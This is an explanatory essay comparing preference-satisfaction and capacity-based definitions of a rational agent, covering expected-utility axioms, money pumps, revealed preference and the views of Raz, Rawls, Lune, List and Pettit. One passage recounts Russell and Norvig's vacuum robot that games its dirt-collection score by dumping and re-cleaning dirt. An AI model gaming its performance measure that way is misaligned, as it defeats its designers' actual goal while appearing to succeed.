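# What makes an agent rational: having certain capacities or satisfying preferences

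## What are the two ways of defining a rational agent?

A rational agent is an agent, most familiarly an adult human, whose conduct can be explained and criticized in terms of reasons, aims or preferences. Economists use such agents in models of markets, philosophers ask what reason requires of them, and some designers of artificial intelligence try to build them. Definitions fall into two groups, those based on whether an agent's choices fit its preferences and those based on what the agent is able to do. Both use a few terms from the theory of choice, which an ordinary decision can illustrate.

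### Preferences, orderings and utility

Suppose Ruth, a nurse, has job offers from a hospital ward in her home town, a better-paying private clinic, and a cruise ship. She prefers the ward to the clinic and the clinic to the ship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". It is an evaluation, unlike Ruth's belief that the clinic pays more, which concerns a matter of fact. It is subjective because it belongs to Ruth, and she may prefer what is not in fact better. It is also comparative, so she can prefer the ward to the clinic even if she dislikes all three jobs.

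Strictly speaking, Ruth ranks states of affairs, or ways things are or could be, rather than jobs. One such state is her working on the ward, living near her parents and earning less. Economists often speak instead of preferences between bundles of goods. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people usually care about goods for what they can get from them. Whether someone prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to burn the wood, build with it or carve it. Preferences between states of affairs bear on actions because actions bring those states about. Ruth ranks the ways things might turn out, and she has to decide which contract to sign, which will affect how they do.

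A preference ordering is a ranking that is complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two alternatives, Ruth either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she finds the ward at least as good as the clinic, and the clinic at least as good as the ship, then she also finds the ward at least as good as the ship.

Given such an ordering, one can write it down in numbers, with 3 for the ward, 2 for the clinic and 1 for the ship. A rule that assigns numbers in this way is a utility function, and for a simple ranking the only condition on it is that

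u(A) > u(B) exactly when the agent prefers A to B.

The numbers 100, 7 and −4 would do just as well, since they put the jobs in the same order. It would be a mistake to read the first set as showing that Ruth likes the ward three times as much as the ship. (With further axioms about preferences between gambles, the numbers can also carry information about how large one difference in preference is beside another.)

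The numbers don't measure pleasure either, although "utility" once meant something close to that. Most economists used to agree that people make decisions in order to get pleasure, and that someone prefers X to Y if X gives her more of it. Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909 attacked this view. Pareto argued that nobody could accurately measure amounts of pleasure, so social scientists should confine themselves to comparisons of more and less. As a result, preference became the basic notion, and utility became a way of describing it.

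### The two definitions

On the preference-satisfaction account, to be a rational agent is to have coherent preferences and to choose what best satisfies them given one's beliefs.

On the capacity account, a rational agent is one that has certain abilities, such as ranking outcomes, seeing how one state of affairs leads to another, and sticking to a plan. It is still a rational agent if it fails to use them well on a given occasion.

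A capacity, in this sense, is an ability that a system keeps across a range of situations, including ones it never meets. Ruth could weigh a fourth offer against the other three even if no fourth offer ever arrives. Writers differ over which capacities matter. According to a 2003 review of his book *Engaging Reason*, for example, the philosopher Joseph Raz holds that people are rational agents because they are able to perceive the normative aspects of the world (roughly, the features that count for or against doing something), appreciate their significance and respond appropriately.

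For much of ordinary life the two definitions give the same verdict, since people who can compare and plan generally choose more or less what they prefer. But they can come apart in both directions. Imagine that the offer from the ward lapses at noon. Ruth knows that she wants it, understands what each contract would commit her to and has had a week to plan her reply. At half past eleven a recruiter rings and flatters her, and she signs with the cruise line, all the while believing that the ward would suit her better and still preferring it. Her choice does not best satisfy her preferences given her beliefs, so in this choice at least she fails the first definition. She passes the second. Her abilities are what they were at breakfast, and she has used them badly. (An economist who reads preferences off choices alone, the approach known as revealed preference, might reply that by signing she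 showed that she preferred the ship.)

The opposite case is a thermostat set to 20 degrees. It switches the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer, and in a well-insulated house it always reaches its set point. An observer can describe its behaviour with a complete and transitive ordering that ranks temperatures higher the closer they are to 20, and each switch moves the room towards a higher-ranked temperature. If fitting this description is all it takes to have preferences and act on them, the thermostat meets the first definition. It lacks the abilities in the second, because it cannot trace how an open window today leads to a large bill next month, and it has no plan to stick to.

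How much the case proves depends on what a preference is, which philosophers of mind have not settled. Christoph Fehige's *Preferences* (2006), in the Encyclopedia of Social Theory, lists several candidates: an attitude that would cause certain actions in certain circumstances, a bare disposition to act, or a disposition to feel better on imagining one scenario than another. A thermostat arguably has bare dispositions to act, but it certainly has none to feel better. Economics has a parallel division. Mentalists take preferences to be states of mind, which humans and perhaps higher animals have. On this view machines, plants and institutions have no preferences, although what they do may be interpretable as choice, as the current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Behaviourists identify preferences with patterns in choice. Functionalists define them by the roles they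 play, for instance in weighing alternatives and motivating action. A mentalist can accept the preference-satisfaction account and still deny that a thermostat is a rational agent.

### Two uses of the word "rational"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "rational" itself. Barnard and Simon (2003), in *Three Paradigms of Rational Agency*, observe that people use it both to classify things and to praise them. When classifying, one asks whether something can be judged rational or irrational at all, and when praising, how well something that can be judged this way is doing.

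A stone that rolls onto a road is neither rational nor irrational, and philosophers sometimes call such things arational. Ruth acted irrationally when she signed with the cruise line, but we can say so only because she is the kind of being that could have done better. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Raz on Vindicating Normativity* (2007), Raz says that pigeons do not have rational capacities and that there is nothing amiss with them. We need to explain what is amiss when a creature that does have such capacities fails to conform to reason on some occasion.

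The classifying use of "rational" came first. According to Broome, in *Reasons and rationality*, the Oxford English Dictionary first records the word in 1398, meaning "having the faculty of reason", and for about two hundred years it had no other meaning. Writers applied it to people, creatures, souls and minds. Since then, "rationality" has also come to refer to a coherent state of mind, roughly one that could have arisen from exercising that faculty. Broome thinks people expect a fully rational person, in the modern sense, to exercise the faculty as well as have it. Someone who could ensure that she intends the means to her ends, but does not, is less than fully rational.

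Raz (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality*, likewise uses the word for either the capacity to appreciate and respond to reasons or, in other contexts, the way a person exercises it. He and Broome disagree about what counts as exercising it badly. Broome had written that a person is necessarily irrational if she does not intend what she believes to be a necessary means to an end she intends. Raz replies largely with cases. A man may intend to retire to the seaside in twenty years, have no intention about how to do it, and be perfectly rational. A smoker who has failed to cut down may believe that he must stop completely and at once, and still be working up the resolve to do it. On Raz's view, neither man is yet irrational. If he is right, a gap between what someone aims at and what she is now doing about it is weaker evidence of irrationality than it looks, and anyone assessing her rationality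 needs to know something about timing and resolve.

The two definitions are compatible if the capacity account only classifies agents and the preference-satisfaction account only evaluates them. Something is then a rational agent if it has the capacities, and it does well to the extent that its choices satisfy its preferences. But defenders of each account have often wanted it both to classify and to evaluate. Coherent preferences and fitting choices can serve as a test of what counts as a rational agent, but then the thermostat is a problem because it might pass. Raz evaluates people by how well they exercise the same capacity that makes them rational agents, and he holds that merely having an end gives someone no reason to pursue it.

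### Rational acts and rational agents

Both acts and agents can be called rational, and it matters which is explained in terms of the other. Broome starts with the agent. On his view, rationality is a property of a person's mind, and other things are rational in a derived sense. A city plan is rational if rational people could have designed it. An act is rational if the person would be no less rational if she did it than if she did not.

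Barnard and Simon quote a definition of the other kind from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook. A rational agent is one that "does the right thing", and the right action is, to a first approximation, the one that will make the agent most successful. Barnard and Simon remark that this includes nothing about the agent itself that would explain why it tends to do what is right. By this definition, any agent that succeeds would be rational. The same textbook goes on to define an "ideal rational agent", which selects its actions based on what it perceives and already knows. This second definition emphasizes the agent's internal workings.

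From this contrast they distinguish two kinds of rational agent. An externally rational agent achieves what an observer would count as a goal, and it counts as rational only because it succeeds. It need not represent the goal, or anything else. An internally rational agent represents a goal and represents its own behaviour as directed towards it, and it counts as rational whether or not it succeeds. If two travellers catch the last train, one because she looked up the timetable and the other because he happened to wander into the station, someone watching the platform could not tell them apart.

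On this view, internal rationality should normally lead to external rationality, but not the reverse. Barnard and Simon also claim that internal rationality depends on external rationality. An internally rational agent follows rules that connect means with ends. Those rules must come either from earlier agents who hit on the successful behaviour without any rule, or from a sort of internal trial and error, in which the agent runs through possible actions and keeps the ones that would work.

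They wanted to advise people who build models of agents, but they thought nobody had access to the internal characteristics of agents they had not designed themselves. They therefore offered three paradigms instead of one definition. In the human paradigm, a rational agent acts or deliberates as a human would, and the observer credits it with beliefs and desires like his own. The procedural paradigm covers agents that follow rules relating means to ends, such as a chess program, and corresponds to internal rationality. The emergent paradigm covers agents with a few simple dispositions and no representation of a goal. In their example of an ant colony, no single ant aims to build an anthill, yet the colony divides the labour and builds one with different parts for different uses.

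Internal rationality is close to the capacity account. External rationality resembles the preference-satisfaction account, but it judges a choice by its results, while the preference-satisfaction account judges it by the agent's beliefs. In an example from Parfit (2001), someone who falsely believes that his hotel is on fire may be rational to jump into the canal, although he only thinks he has a reason to. Given his beliefs, jumping best satisfies his preference for staying alive, but in fact he gets wet and is no safer. In Parfit's companion case, a dangerous treatment would save your life, but you do not know this. Taking it would be irrational, even though you would live.

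### What it means to satisfy a preference

In the theory of choice, a preference is satisfied when the preferred state of affairs comes about. The word does not describe a feeling, as it does in everyday English. Suppose Ruth wants the ward job but, if she cannot have it, would prefer that it go to her friend rather than a stranger. If her friend gets it, Ruth's preference is satisfied even if she never finds out. If Ruth had got the job herself and found it disappointing, her preference for having it would still have been satisfied.

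Whether satisfying someone's preferences makes her life go better is a separate question. Some philosophers and economists have held that a person's good consists in the satisfaction of her preferences or desires. Among the cases they disagree about are those in which a person never learns that her desire was satisfied. In a standard example, which *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* discusses, a person wants a stranger to be in good health. The stranger is healthy, but the person never finds out, and many readers doubt that she has gained anything.

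Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that people's preferences are not always self-interested, and that even self-interested people may prefer what is worse for them because they believe something false. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, argues that satisfying only well-informed and rational preferences does not constitute well-being either.

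The preference-satisfaction account of rational agency makes no claim of this kind. Ruth might rank the ward job first out of duty to her ageing parents, take it, and have a duller and poorer life than she would have had at the clinic. On this account, her choice would be rational because it best satisfied her preferences. Someone who thinks she sacrificed her own good could still agree that it was rational.

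## How does the preference-satisfaction account work?

The preference-satisfaction account combines two ideas. David Hume stated the first in the eighteenth century: reasoning can show people how to get what they want but cannot settle what they want. The second, which came later, is that a person's preferences should fit together in certain precise ways. Frank Ramsey in 1926, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, and Leonard Savage in 1954 specified those ways and worked out what follows when preferences conform to them.

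### Hume on reason and desire

Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, argued that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market, and without some such desire he would have no interest in the total. Reasoning can show that one thing causes another, but this affects what we do only if we already care about the cause or the effect. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", which include what we would now call desires.

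On this view, a desire can be unreasonable only because of a mistaken judgement that accompanies it. Someone may want a thing that does not exist, or choose means that will not achieve her end because she is wrong about cause and effect. Hume gives the example of longing for a fruit he thinks is delicious, a desire that ends once someone convinces him it is not. Without such a mistake, it is not contrary to reason even to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". Hume added that the same is true of preferring what one admits is one's own lesser good. So if Ruth, the nurse with three job offers, ranked the cruise ship first while admitting that it would be worse for her, Hume would find no fault in her reasoning.

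In *Rational Choice*, a survey of work by economists and philosophers, Sugden (1991) doubts that Hume's view can support all of the theory of choice that economists often trace to him. For Hume, passions are facts about a person, like thirst, and are neither consistent nor inconsistent with one another. Suppose Ruth preferred the ward to the clinic, the clinic to the ship and the ship to the ward. A follower of Hume could call these preferences irrational only if they rested on a false belief, and they may not.

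Nineteenth-century economists such as William Stanley Jevons used psychology to explain why preferences are ordered. If every desire is at bottom a desire for more of a single quantity, pleasure minus pain, then options can be ranked by how much of it they offer. When economists stopped explaining choice by pleasure, they needed another reason to expect preferences to be ordered, and they came to present order as a requirement of rationality itself.

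### The axioms

Once utility was no longer treated as a quantity of pleasure, it was harder to explain how to choose among gambles. An old rule was to multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, add up the results and take the gamble with the highest total. The rule makes no sense if utilities only rank outcomes. Ruth's ranking of the ward, the clinic and the ship can be written as 3, 2 and 1, or just as well as 100, 7 and −4. An even chance of the ward or the ship comes to 2 on the first set of numbers, the same as the clinic, but 48 on the second, far above the clinic's 7.

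Ramsey solved this by considering preferences between gambles as well as between outcomes, because preferences between gambles contain more information than a ranking of outcomes alone. Von Neumann later found a simpler version of this idea, which he and Morgenstern published in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. The book aimed to describe exactly what it means for an individual to seek maximum utility.

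In their theory a gamble, or lottery, is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Write pA + (1−p)C for the gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. A sure outcome counts as a gamble with probability 1. As before, the agent may prefer A to B (A ≻ B) or be indifferent between them (A ∼ B), and A ≽ B means that one or the other holds. Demski, a researcher in AI alignment, lists the axioms in their usual modern form:

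- Completeness: for any gambles A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both).
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a probability p such that B ∼ pA + (1−p)C.
- Independence: for any gamble C and any p greater than 0, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.

Continuity means that any outcome, however good or bad, can be offset if its probability is small enough. Independence applies to gambles that share an outcome, such as two gambles on a coin toss that pay the same prize on tails, while on heads the first pays A and the second pays B. If Ruth prefers A to B, she should prefer the first gamble, since she does no worse on tails and better on heads.

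The theory also needs a rule about gambles whose prizes are further gambles. Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, calls it the reduction postulate: an agent is indifferent between a gamble in several stages and a single-stage gamble with the same final prizes and the same overall probabilities. Someone who enjoys the extra stages for their own sake violates this postulate. Hausman sees nothing irrational in such enjoyment and suggests that the postulate may only limit the cases to which the theory applies.

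### What the representation theorem proves

If an agent's preferences satisfy these conditions, there is a utility function u such that

A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B),

where EU stands for expected utility, the average of the utilities of a gamble's outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

EU(pA + (1−p)C) = p·u(A) + (1−p)·u(C).

The function u is also nearly unique, since any other function that represents the same preferences in this way has the form a·u + b, with a greater than 0. Hausman compares this to temperature, where the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales have different zeros and degree sizes, but the larger of two intervals on one scale is also the larger on the other.

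Let A be the ward, B the clinic and C the ship, and suppose that Ruth prefers A to B and B to C. We are free to choose the two ends of the scale, so set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Now offer her the clinic for certain or a gamble between the ward and the ship, and vary the odds until she is indifferent. Say this happens when the gamble gives a 0.7 chance of the ward and a 0.3 chance of the ship. Then

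u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

We can use this one answer to work out what Ruth should choose in cases she has never faced. Suppose she must choose between a gamble with a 0.9 chance of the ward and a 0.1 chance of the ship, and a coin toss between the ward and the clinic. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.9 and the coin toss 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, so she should take the gamble.

The axioms lead to the same answer without any utilities. Ruth is indifferent between the clinic and her 0.7 gamble, so by independence she can replace the clinic with that gamble in the coin toss. The coin toss then gives her the ward with probability 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.85 and the ship with probability 0.15. Both alternatives are now gambles between the ward and the ship, and the first has the better odds.

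The utility function describes Ruth's preferences and need not correspond to any calculation in her head. If a colleague's utility for the clinic is also 0.7, we cannot conclude that the two of them like the clinic equally well, because we chose 0 and 1 separately for each person.

The theorem also applies only to people whose preferences satisfy the axioms. It does not show that anyone's preferences do or ought to, and experimenters have found many people whose preferences do not. Hausman imagines Arlo, who prefers $100 to $10 and $10 to slow fatal torture. The continuity axiom implies that Arlo would accept some chance of torture, perhaps an extremely small one, to have $100 instead of $10. If he refuses however small the chance, the theorem no longer applies to him, but showing that he is irrational takes a separate argument.

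### Getting beliefs from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern could take the probabilities as given, as they are in a casino. But Ruth isn't given the probability that the clinic will close next year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the mathematics of expected utility works equally well with objective chances or a person's degrees of belief. Ramsey and Savage took probabilities to be degrees of belief and worked out how to recover them from preferences too.

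Ramsey's method, as *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* summarises it, begins with a proposition that the agent does not care about in itself and thinks as likely to be true as false. For Ruth, this might be that a coin lands heads. We can check by offering her two bets, one that gives her the ward on heads and the ship on tails, and one that does the reverse. If she prefers the ward to the ship but is indifferent between the bets, she must think heads and tails equally likely. We can then use the coin to measure how strongly she prefers some things to others. A fourth job that she ranked level with either bet would lie exactly halfway between the ward and the ship on her scale of preference, and further comparisons of this kind fill in the rest of the scale. Once we have the scale, we can use her attitude to other bets to work out how likely she thinks other propositions are.

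Savage built a complete theory along these lines. It begins with states of the world, exactly one of which is actual, and consequences, which are things that may happen to the person choosing. An act assigns a consequence to every state. Signing with the clinic, for instance, leads to a well-paid job if the clinic stays open and to unemployment if it closes. Savage proved that if someone's preferences between acts satisfy his axioms, there are a utility function u on consequences and a single probability function p on states such that she weakly prefers act f to act g exactly when

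Σ p(s)·u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s)·u(g(s)),

where each sum runs over all the states s.

This theory defines belief in terms of preference. Suppose Ruth would rather get £100 if the clinic closes than £100 if the cruise line fails. By Savage's definition, she thinks the closure is more probable. Two people with the same evidence may assign different probabilities and both be reasonable, as long as each person's probabilities obey the usual laws. Someone whose probabilities break those laws can be sold a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that is certain to lose money. Suppose a man is 60 per cent confident that it will rain and also 60 per cent confident that it won't. He will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. He spends £1.20 and gets back £1 whatever the weather.

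Savage compared his axioms to logic, which can expose a contradiction among someone's beliefs without showing which of them is false. He wanted to use them "to police my own decisions for consistency". Sugden suggests that this makes most sense if we think of a choice as committing the chooser to reasons. Two choices are then inconsistent if no single set of reasons could lead to both. This goes beyond Hume, who did not consider inconsistent desires a defect.

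Hausman summarizes the full account, which includes beliefs, as follows: someone's choices are rational if and only if her preferences satisfy the axioms, her degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, and, among the options she believes she has, there is none she prefers to the one she chooses. In *Nonlinear Preferences and Utility Theory*, a book largely about rival theories, Fishburn (1988) acknowledged that these models had become the widely adopted paradigm of rational decision under uncertainty.

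### The money pump

The best-known argument that preferences should not run in a circle goes back to a remark of Ramsey's, that a cunning bettor could exploit anyone who broke his axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A. She walks into a shop with A and is willing to pay 1 unit of money for any exchange that gets her a stamp she prefers. The dealer offers her C for A, then B for C, then A for B:

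| Trade | Stamp she now holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | 0 |
| A for C | C | 1 |
| C for B | B | 2 |
| B for A | A | 3 |

She preferred each exchange to keeping what she had, yet she ends up with her original stamp and is 3 units poorer. The dealer can repeat the exchanges until she runs out of money.

For the pump to work, it must be possible to combine stamps with money, and at every stage there must be some sum that the collector would still pay to trade up, whatever has gone before. If she stops paying once she notices that she is back at A, the dealer's profit is limited to three units. The argument is also about how people ought to choose, as Blume and Easley (2007), in *Rationality*, point out. They complain that economics textbooks use it to support the claim that consumers' preferences are in fact transitive, when all it does is invite the reader to agree that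 he would not fall into such a trap. (Philosophers have also tried to build money pumps against people whose preferences have gaps, which raises separate difficulties.)

Other arguments for transitivity do not involve a dealer. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no best option when she has to pick one of the three stamps, because whichever she picks, she prefers another. She therefore cannot follow the advice to choose what best satisfies her preferences. Donald Davidson went further and compared "prefers" to "is longer than". If we found three rods each longer than the next, with the last longer than the first, we would not know what it meant to give their lengths in numbers. In his view, transitivity is likewise part of what "prefer" means.

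An agent accused of having intransitive preferences might escape the charge by describing her options more finely. In Hausman's example, Jack prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. But he may reply that having x when he could have had y is a different option from having x when he could have had z. There are then four options instead of three, and his preferences are no longer circular. If this reply is always available, nobody violates transitivity and the axiom has no content. John Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. This prevents agents from always escaping the charge, but it requires a view about which preferences are rational, and the axioms were meant to work without one.

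### Are preferences patterns of choice or states of mind?

The axioms constrain preferences but do not specify what preferences are. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without referring to mental states. His method depends on a consistency condition, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires that someone who chooses x when y is available never chooses y alone when x is available.

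If a person chooses from every set of options and her choices satisfy the weak axiom, they are exactly the options ranked highest by a complete and transitive relation, R. Let "xRy" mean that x is among her choices from some set that includes y. R is complete because she has to take something from each pair. To see that it is transitive, suppose that xRy and yRz, and that she chooses from all three options. If z is among her choices, the weak axiom implies that y is too, and if y is, so is x. So x is among her choices in any case, which means that xRz. On Samuelson's approach, R is her preference ordering. Savage similarly took preferring f to g to mean, loosely, that one would decide on f if one had to choose between them, and he rejected questions about what people find by introspection.

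The preference-satisfaction account is attractive partly because choices can be observed, while people often explain their own motives poorly. The philosopher David Gauthier counted both what people say and what they choose. The preference-satisfaction account also applies to anything that selects among alternatives.

Hausman thinks that defining preferences by choices fails even in economics. To predict whether Darcy will propose to Elizabeth in *Pride and Prejudice*, a game theorist has to know whether he would prefer her to accept or refuse, a choice that only she can make. Hypothetical choices are no more observable than states of mind, so a defender can't keep preferences observable by appealing to what Darcy would choose if it were up to him. Choices also depend on beliefs. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, when she is only drugged. If choices defined preferences,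 he would have preferred death to eloping with her, but he actually preferred eloping. Hausman concludes that choices are at most evidence of preferences, and only if we assume something about the chooser's beliefs. He takes preferences to be mental evaluations of alternatives, all things considered, that combine with beliefs to bring about choices.

Johanna Thoma has defended revealed preference by letting the agent's beliefs define what he is choosing between. Romeo, as he saw it, chose between dying and living without Juliet, so his choice reveals which he preferred. Hausman replies that nobody can then tell what Romeo chose without knowing what he believed, and that the problem of Darcy remains. This is a strong objection to Samuelson, who aimed to rely only on what can be observed, but a weaker one to someone who accepts talk of beliefs and wants only to avoid treating preferences as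 a further kind of mental state. Blume and Easley report that many economists endorse the behavioural view but in practice explain markets by what traders want and believe.

Whether Ruth went against her preferences when she signed with the cruise line depends on which of these readings we use. On the behavioural reading, that choice alone cannot go against her preferences, though it may be inconsistent with her other choices.

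### Russell and Norvig's rational agent

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig brought the account into artificial intelligence as a definition of what the field should try to build. In their textbook, an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. Given what it has perceived and already knows, their "ideal rational agent" takes the action it can expect to do best by some measure of performance. This is close to Savage's theory, with the performance measure serving as the utility function and perceptions and prior knowledge supplying the beliefs. Because the definition depends on expected performance, a rational agent can still get a bad result through bad luck.

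Ruth's utility function summarizes her own preferences, while the measure for a machine usually comes from its designer. Russell and Norvig give the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that scores points for the amount of dirt it picks up. The robot scores highest by cleaning the floor, tipping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. A robot that does this is perfectly rational by the definition, but its designer made a mistake and should have rewarded a clean floor instead.

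### Why its defenders think it is enough

Defenders value the account partly because it is exact. They can say which axiom a set of preferences violates and prove what follows from keeping or dropping that axiom. When psychologists find that people choose differently depending on how an experimenter describes the same options, defenders can identify the requirement those choices violate. They can also point out that coherence is demanding. Hausman observes that satisfying the axioms can be hard mental work, and an agent that managed it over a wide range of gambles would have to be comparing outcomes and keeping track of probabilities somehow. If so, the definition may not need to list those abilities separately.

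The account is also neutral about aims. Someone may want money, a quiet life or the ruin of her enemies, and an economist or an engineer can use the same theory without deciding whether she is right to want it. But her preferences must not conflict with one another. In one of Hausman's examples, Peter prefers a side dish of mouse droppings to carrots, which is no fault by itself. If he also prefers being healthy to being ill, and knows the droppings would make him ill, his preferences conflict. Critics think that some aims are irrational however well they fit with the rest. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who does not mind what happens to him on any future Tuesday. A defender can answer that this man has strange concerns but may still pursue them rationally.

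The axioms don't depend on what the agent is made of. Many game theorists have kept Samuelson's reading of utility for this reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*. They want their theory to cover "a person, a bear, a bee, a firm or a country", so they define an agent partly as something that acts to maximise a utility function. The maximising may result from conscious calculation, or from habits that natural selection or market competition has built up. A firm that always moves its money to the most profitable line of business can therefore qualify as an agent whether or not it has a mind.

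## Which capacities have been proposed as the mark of a rational agent?

The game theorists' definition allows a firm to be an agent whatever goes on inside it. A capacity account would also require us to know what the firm can do. Philosophers, and more recently computer scientists, have listed the relevant abilities for purposes as different as developing a theory of justice and comparing animals with machines. Some of the lists define a rational agent, while others define an intentional agent or simply an agent, which partly explains why some are more demanding than others.

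### Rawls's rational persons

John Rawls, who later wrote *A Theory of Justice*, gave one of these lists in passing. Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, imagined people who already live under shared institutions and who discuss how they will judge complaints about them. He called the institutions practices. A practice, in his sense, is an activity that gets its structure from rules about roles, moves, penalties and so on, like a game, a trial, a market or a system of property. He assumed that the people were rational, by which he meant that

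- they have a fairly accurate knowledge of their own interests;
- they can work out the likely consequences of adopting one practice rather than another;
- they can keep to a course of action once they have decided on it;
- they can resist temptation and the prospect of immediate gain;
- the mere knowledge that others are better off does not, within limits, make them very unhappy.

These qualities matter for the discussion he had in mind. Anyone may propose a principle for judging complaints, but if the others accept it, it will also bind the proposer in later cases that she cannot foresee. Suppose a farmer with a good well proposes that water belongs to whoever finds it. She needs to know how much she depends on water, and to see that in a dry year she could have to buy it from a neighbour under this principle. If that year comes, she will also have to resist taking water from the neighbour's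 well. The others would have little reason to make an agreement with her if they thought she couldn't.

Rawls remarked that only the point about envy added anything to the usual definition of rationality. He needed it because his principles of justice permit inequalities that can be expected to benefit everyone. If higher pay attracts better doctors and everyone's health improves, a person who could not bear the doctors' good fortune might reject an arrangement that benefits her. Rawls thought rational people might well still be upset by an inequality that they thought unjust, or that came from chance and served no useful common purpose.

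Freedom from envy is hard to regard as an ability. An envious person may trace the consequences of the doctors' pay correctly and still mind them. On the preference-satisfaction account, she has a preference about her position relative to other people, and she can pursue it as rationally as any other. Knowing one's interests is not quite an ability either, because someone could be good at finding out what is in her interest and still be wrong about it. The other three items are abilities in the ordinary sense, since a person can have them without using them.

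### Lune's four conditions

Lune (2003), in *A Theory of Strategy*, a master's thesis in philosophy, combined Rawls's list with ideas from Peter Danielson, who had built artificial players with different dispositions and compared how they did in games. According to Lune, a rational agent is capable of

1. seeing how one state of affairs is related to another;
2. picking out the state it prefers and acting to bring it about;
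3. redescribing sets of actions as practices;
4. finding out which practices it prefers.

Lune defines a practice as a set of actions that belong together. His example is baseball, which consists of a pitcher, a batter, a playing field and so on, but he also counts a single person's regular exercise as a practice. His notion is therefore broader than Rawls's, which concerned institutions.

Suppose Ruth, the nurse with the job offers, is deciding in January whether to take up running in the evenings. She gets out of breath on the stairs at work. To think about this at all, she has to relate states of affairs. She sees that regular running leads to being fit, and that being fit leads to finishing a shift with some energy left. Without this ability, she could still wish she were fitter, but she would not know that running affects fitness.

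She also has to identify the state she prefers and act to bring it about. Ruth compares ending the year fit with ending it as she is now, prefers to be fit, and buys running shoes. A colleague who knew as much about exercise but did not care about being fit would have no use for that knowledge.

These two abilities may not be enough to get Ruth out for a run on a wet Tuesday. Suppose each run reduces her comfort by 1 unit, being fit by December is worth 150 units to her, and she will be fit if she runs on roughly 100 evenings. One run will hardly affect whether she is fit in December, so tonight's run, taken alone, loses her 1 unit and gains her almost nothing. If she considers each evening separately, she will stay in every time and end the year unfit. But she can also redescribe the runs as parts of a practice, regular exercise. The practice loses her about 100 units and gains her 150,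 so she ends up about 50 units better off than if she stays in.

Finally, Ruth has to find out which practice she prefers. She could run, swim twice a week or leave things as they are, and she may not know how she ranks these until she has tried them. Lune counts the effort of finding out as a drawback of the practice itself. If spending three months trying out swimming pools would outweigh the benefit of a better choice, she would do well to settle on running early.

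In Lune's example, someone is deciding whether to eat chocolate cake tonight, but he also wants to win the annual weigh-in with his siblings at Christmas. Eating the cake might be rational if he thinks only of today, and irrational if he thinks of Christmas. If he exercises regularly, he can eat the cake and still win. Regular exercise removes the conflict between the near goal and the distant one, which comparing the two goals more carefully could not do.

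An expected-utility theorist could reply that running on 100 evenings is just another option that Ruth can rank. That seems right, because the practice ranks highest under the ordinary theory once it is among her options. But the theory takes her options as given, and the ability to redescribe actions helps explain how she comes to consider this one.

None of the four conditions ensures that Ruth is still running in March. The abilities Rawls describes, to keep to a course and resist temptation, would help. Lune says that, for both Rawls and Danielson, a rational agent can turn down an immediate gain for greater utility later, but he leaves this off the numbered list. He adds that rational agents are disposed to maximise utility. His definition therefore combines the two accounts, with the abilities serving an agent who is trying to satisfy her preferences, including those among practices.

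### Believing, wanting and acting on both

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proposed a much shorter set of requirements in their 2011 book on group agency. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) restates them. An intentional agent must have representational states, which encode how things are, motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be, and the capacity to interact with its environment on the basis of both. For example, if List goes to the kitchen to get tea, his belief that there is tea there and his desire for some together explain why he went.

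Pettit gives a simpler case, a robot that sets fallen objects upright. If it finds a bottle on its side, he writes, it must be able to adjust its behaviour to the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction. Without that ability, it might still stand the odd bottle up by making the same sweep of the arm every time. The need to adjust gives the robot a use for representations. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) describes List and Pettit's motivational states as "desires or preferences", and the robot seems to need only one, a desire for objects to be upright.

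List thinks that firms, courts and states can meet these conditions. Economists and political scientists explain what such bodies do by treating them as agents with goals. He argues that if we cannot explain something's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property. Treating the pedestrians on a street as one agent would explain nothing extra, so they do not qualify. He suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested utility maximiser better than any human does.

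Lune was more doubtful about groups. He thought that people usually ascribe beliefs and desires to individuals, and that groups as such can't predict what will happen. To include them anyway, he used the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. We treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on them. Dennett calls anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict this way an intentional system. On this approach, we can credit a firm with beliefs without finding anything inside it that resembles a belief in a human head.

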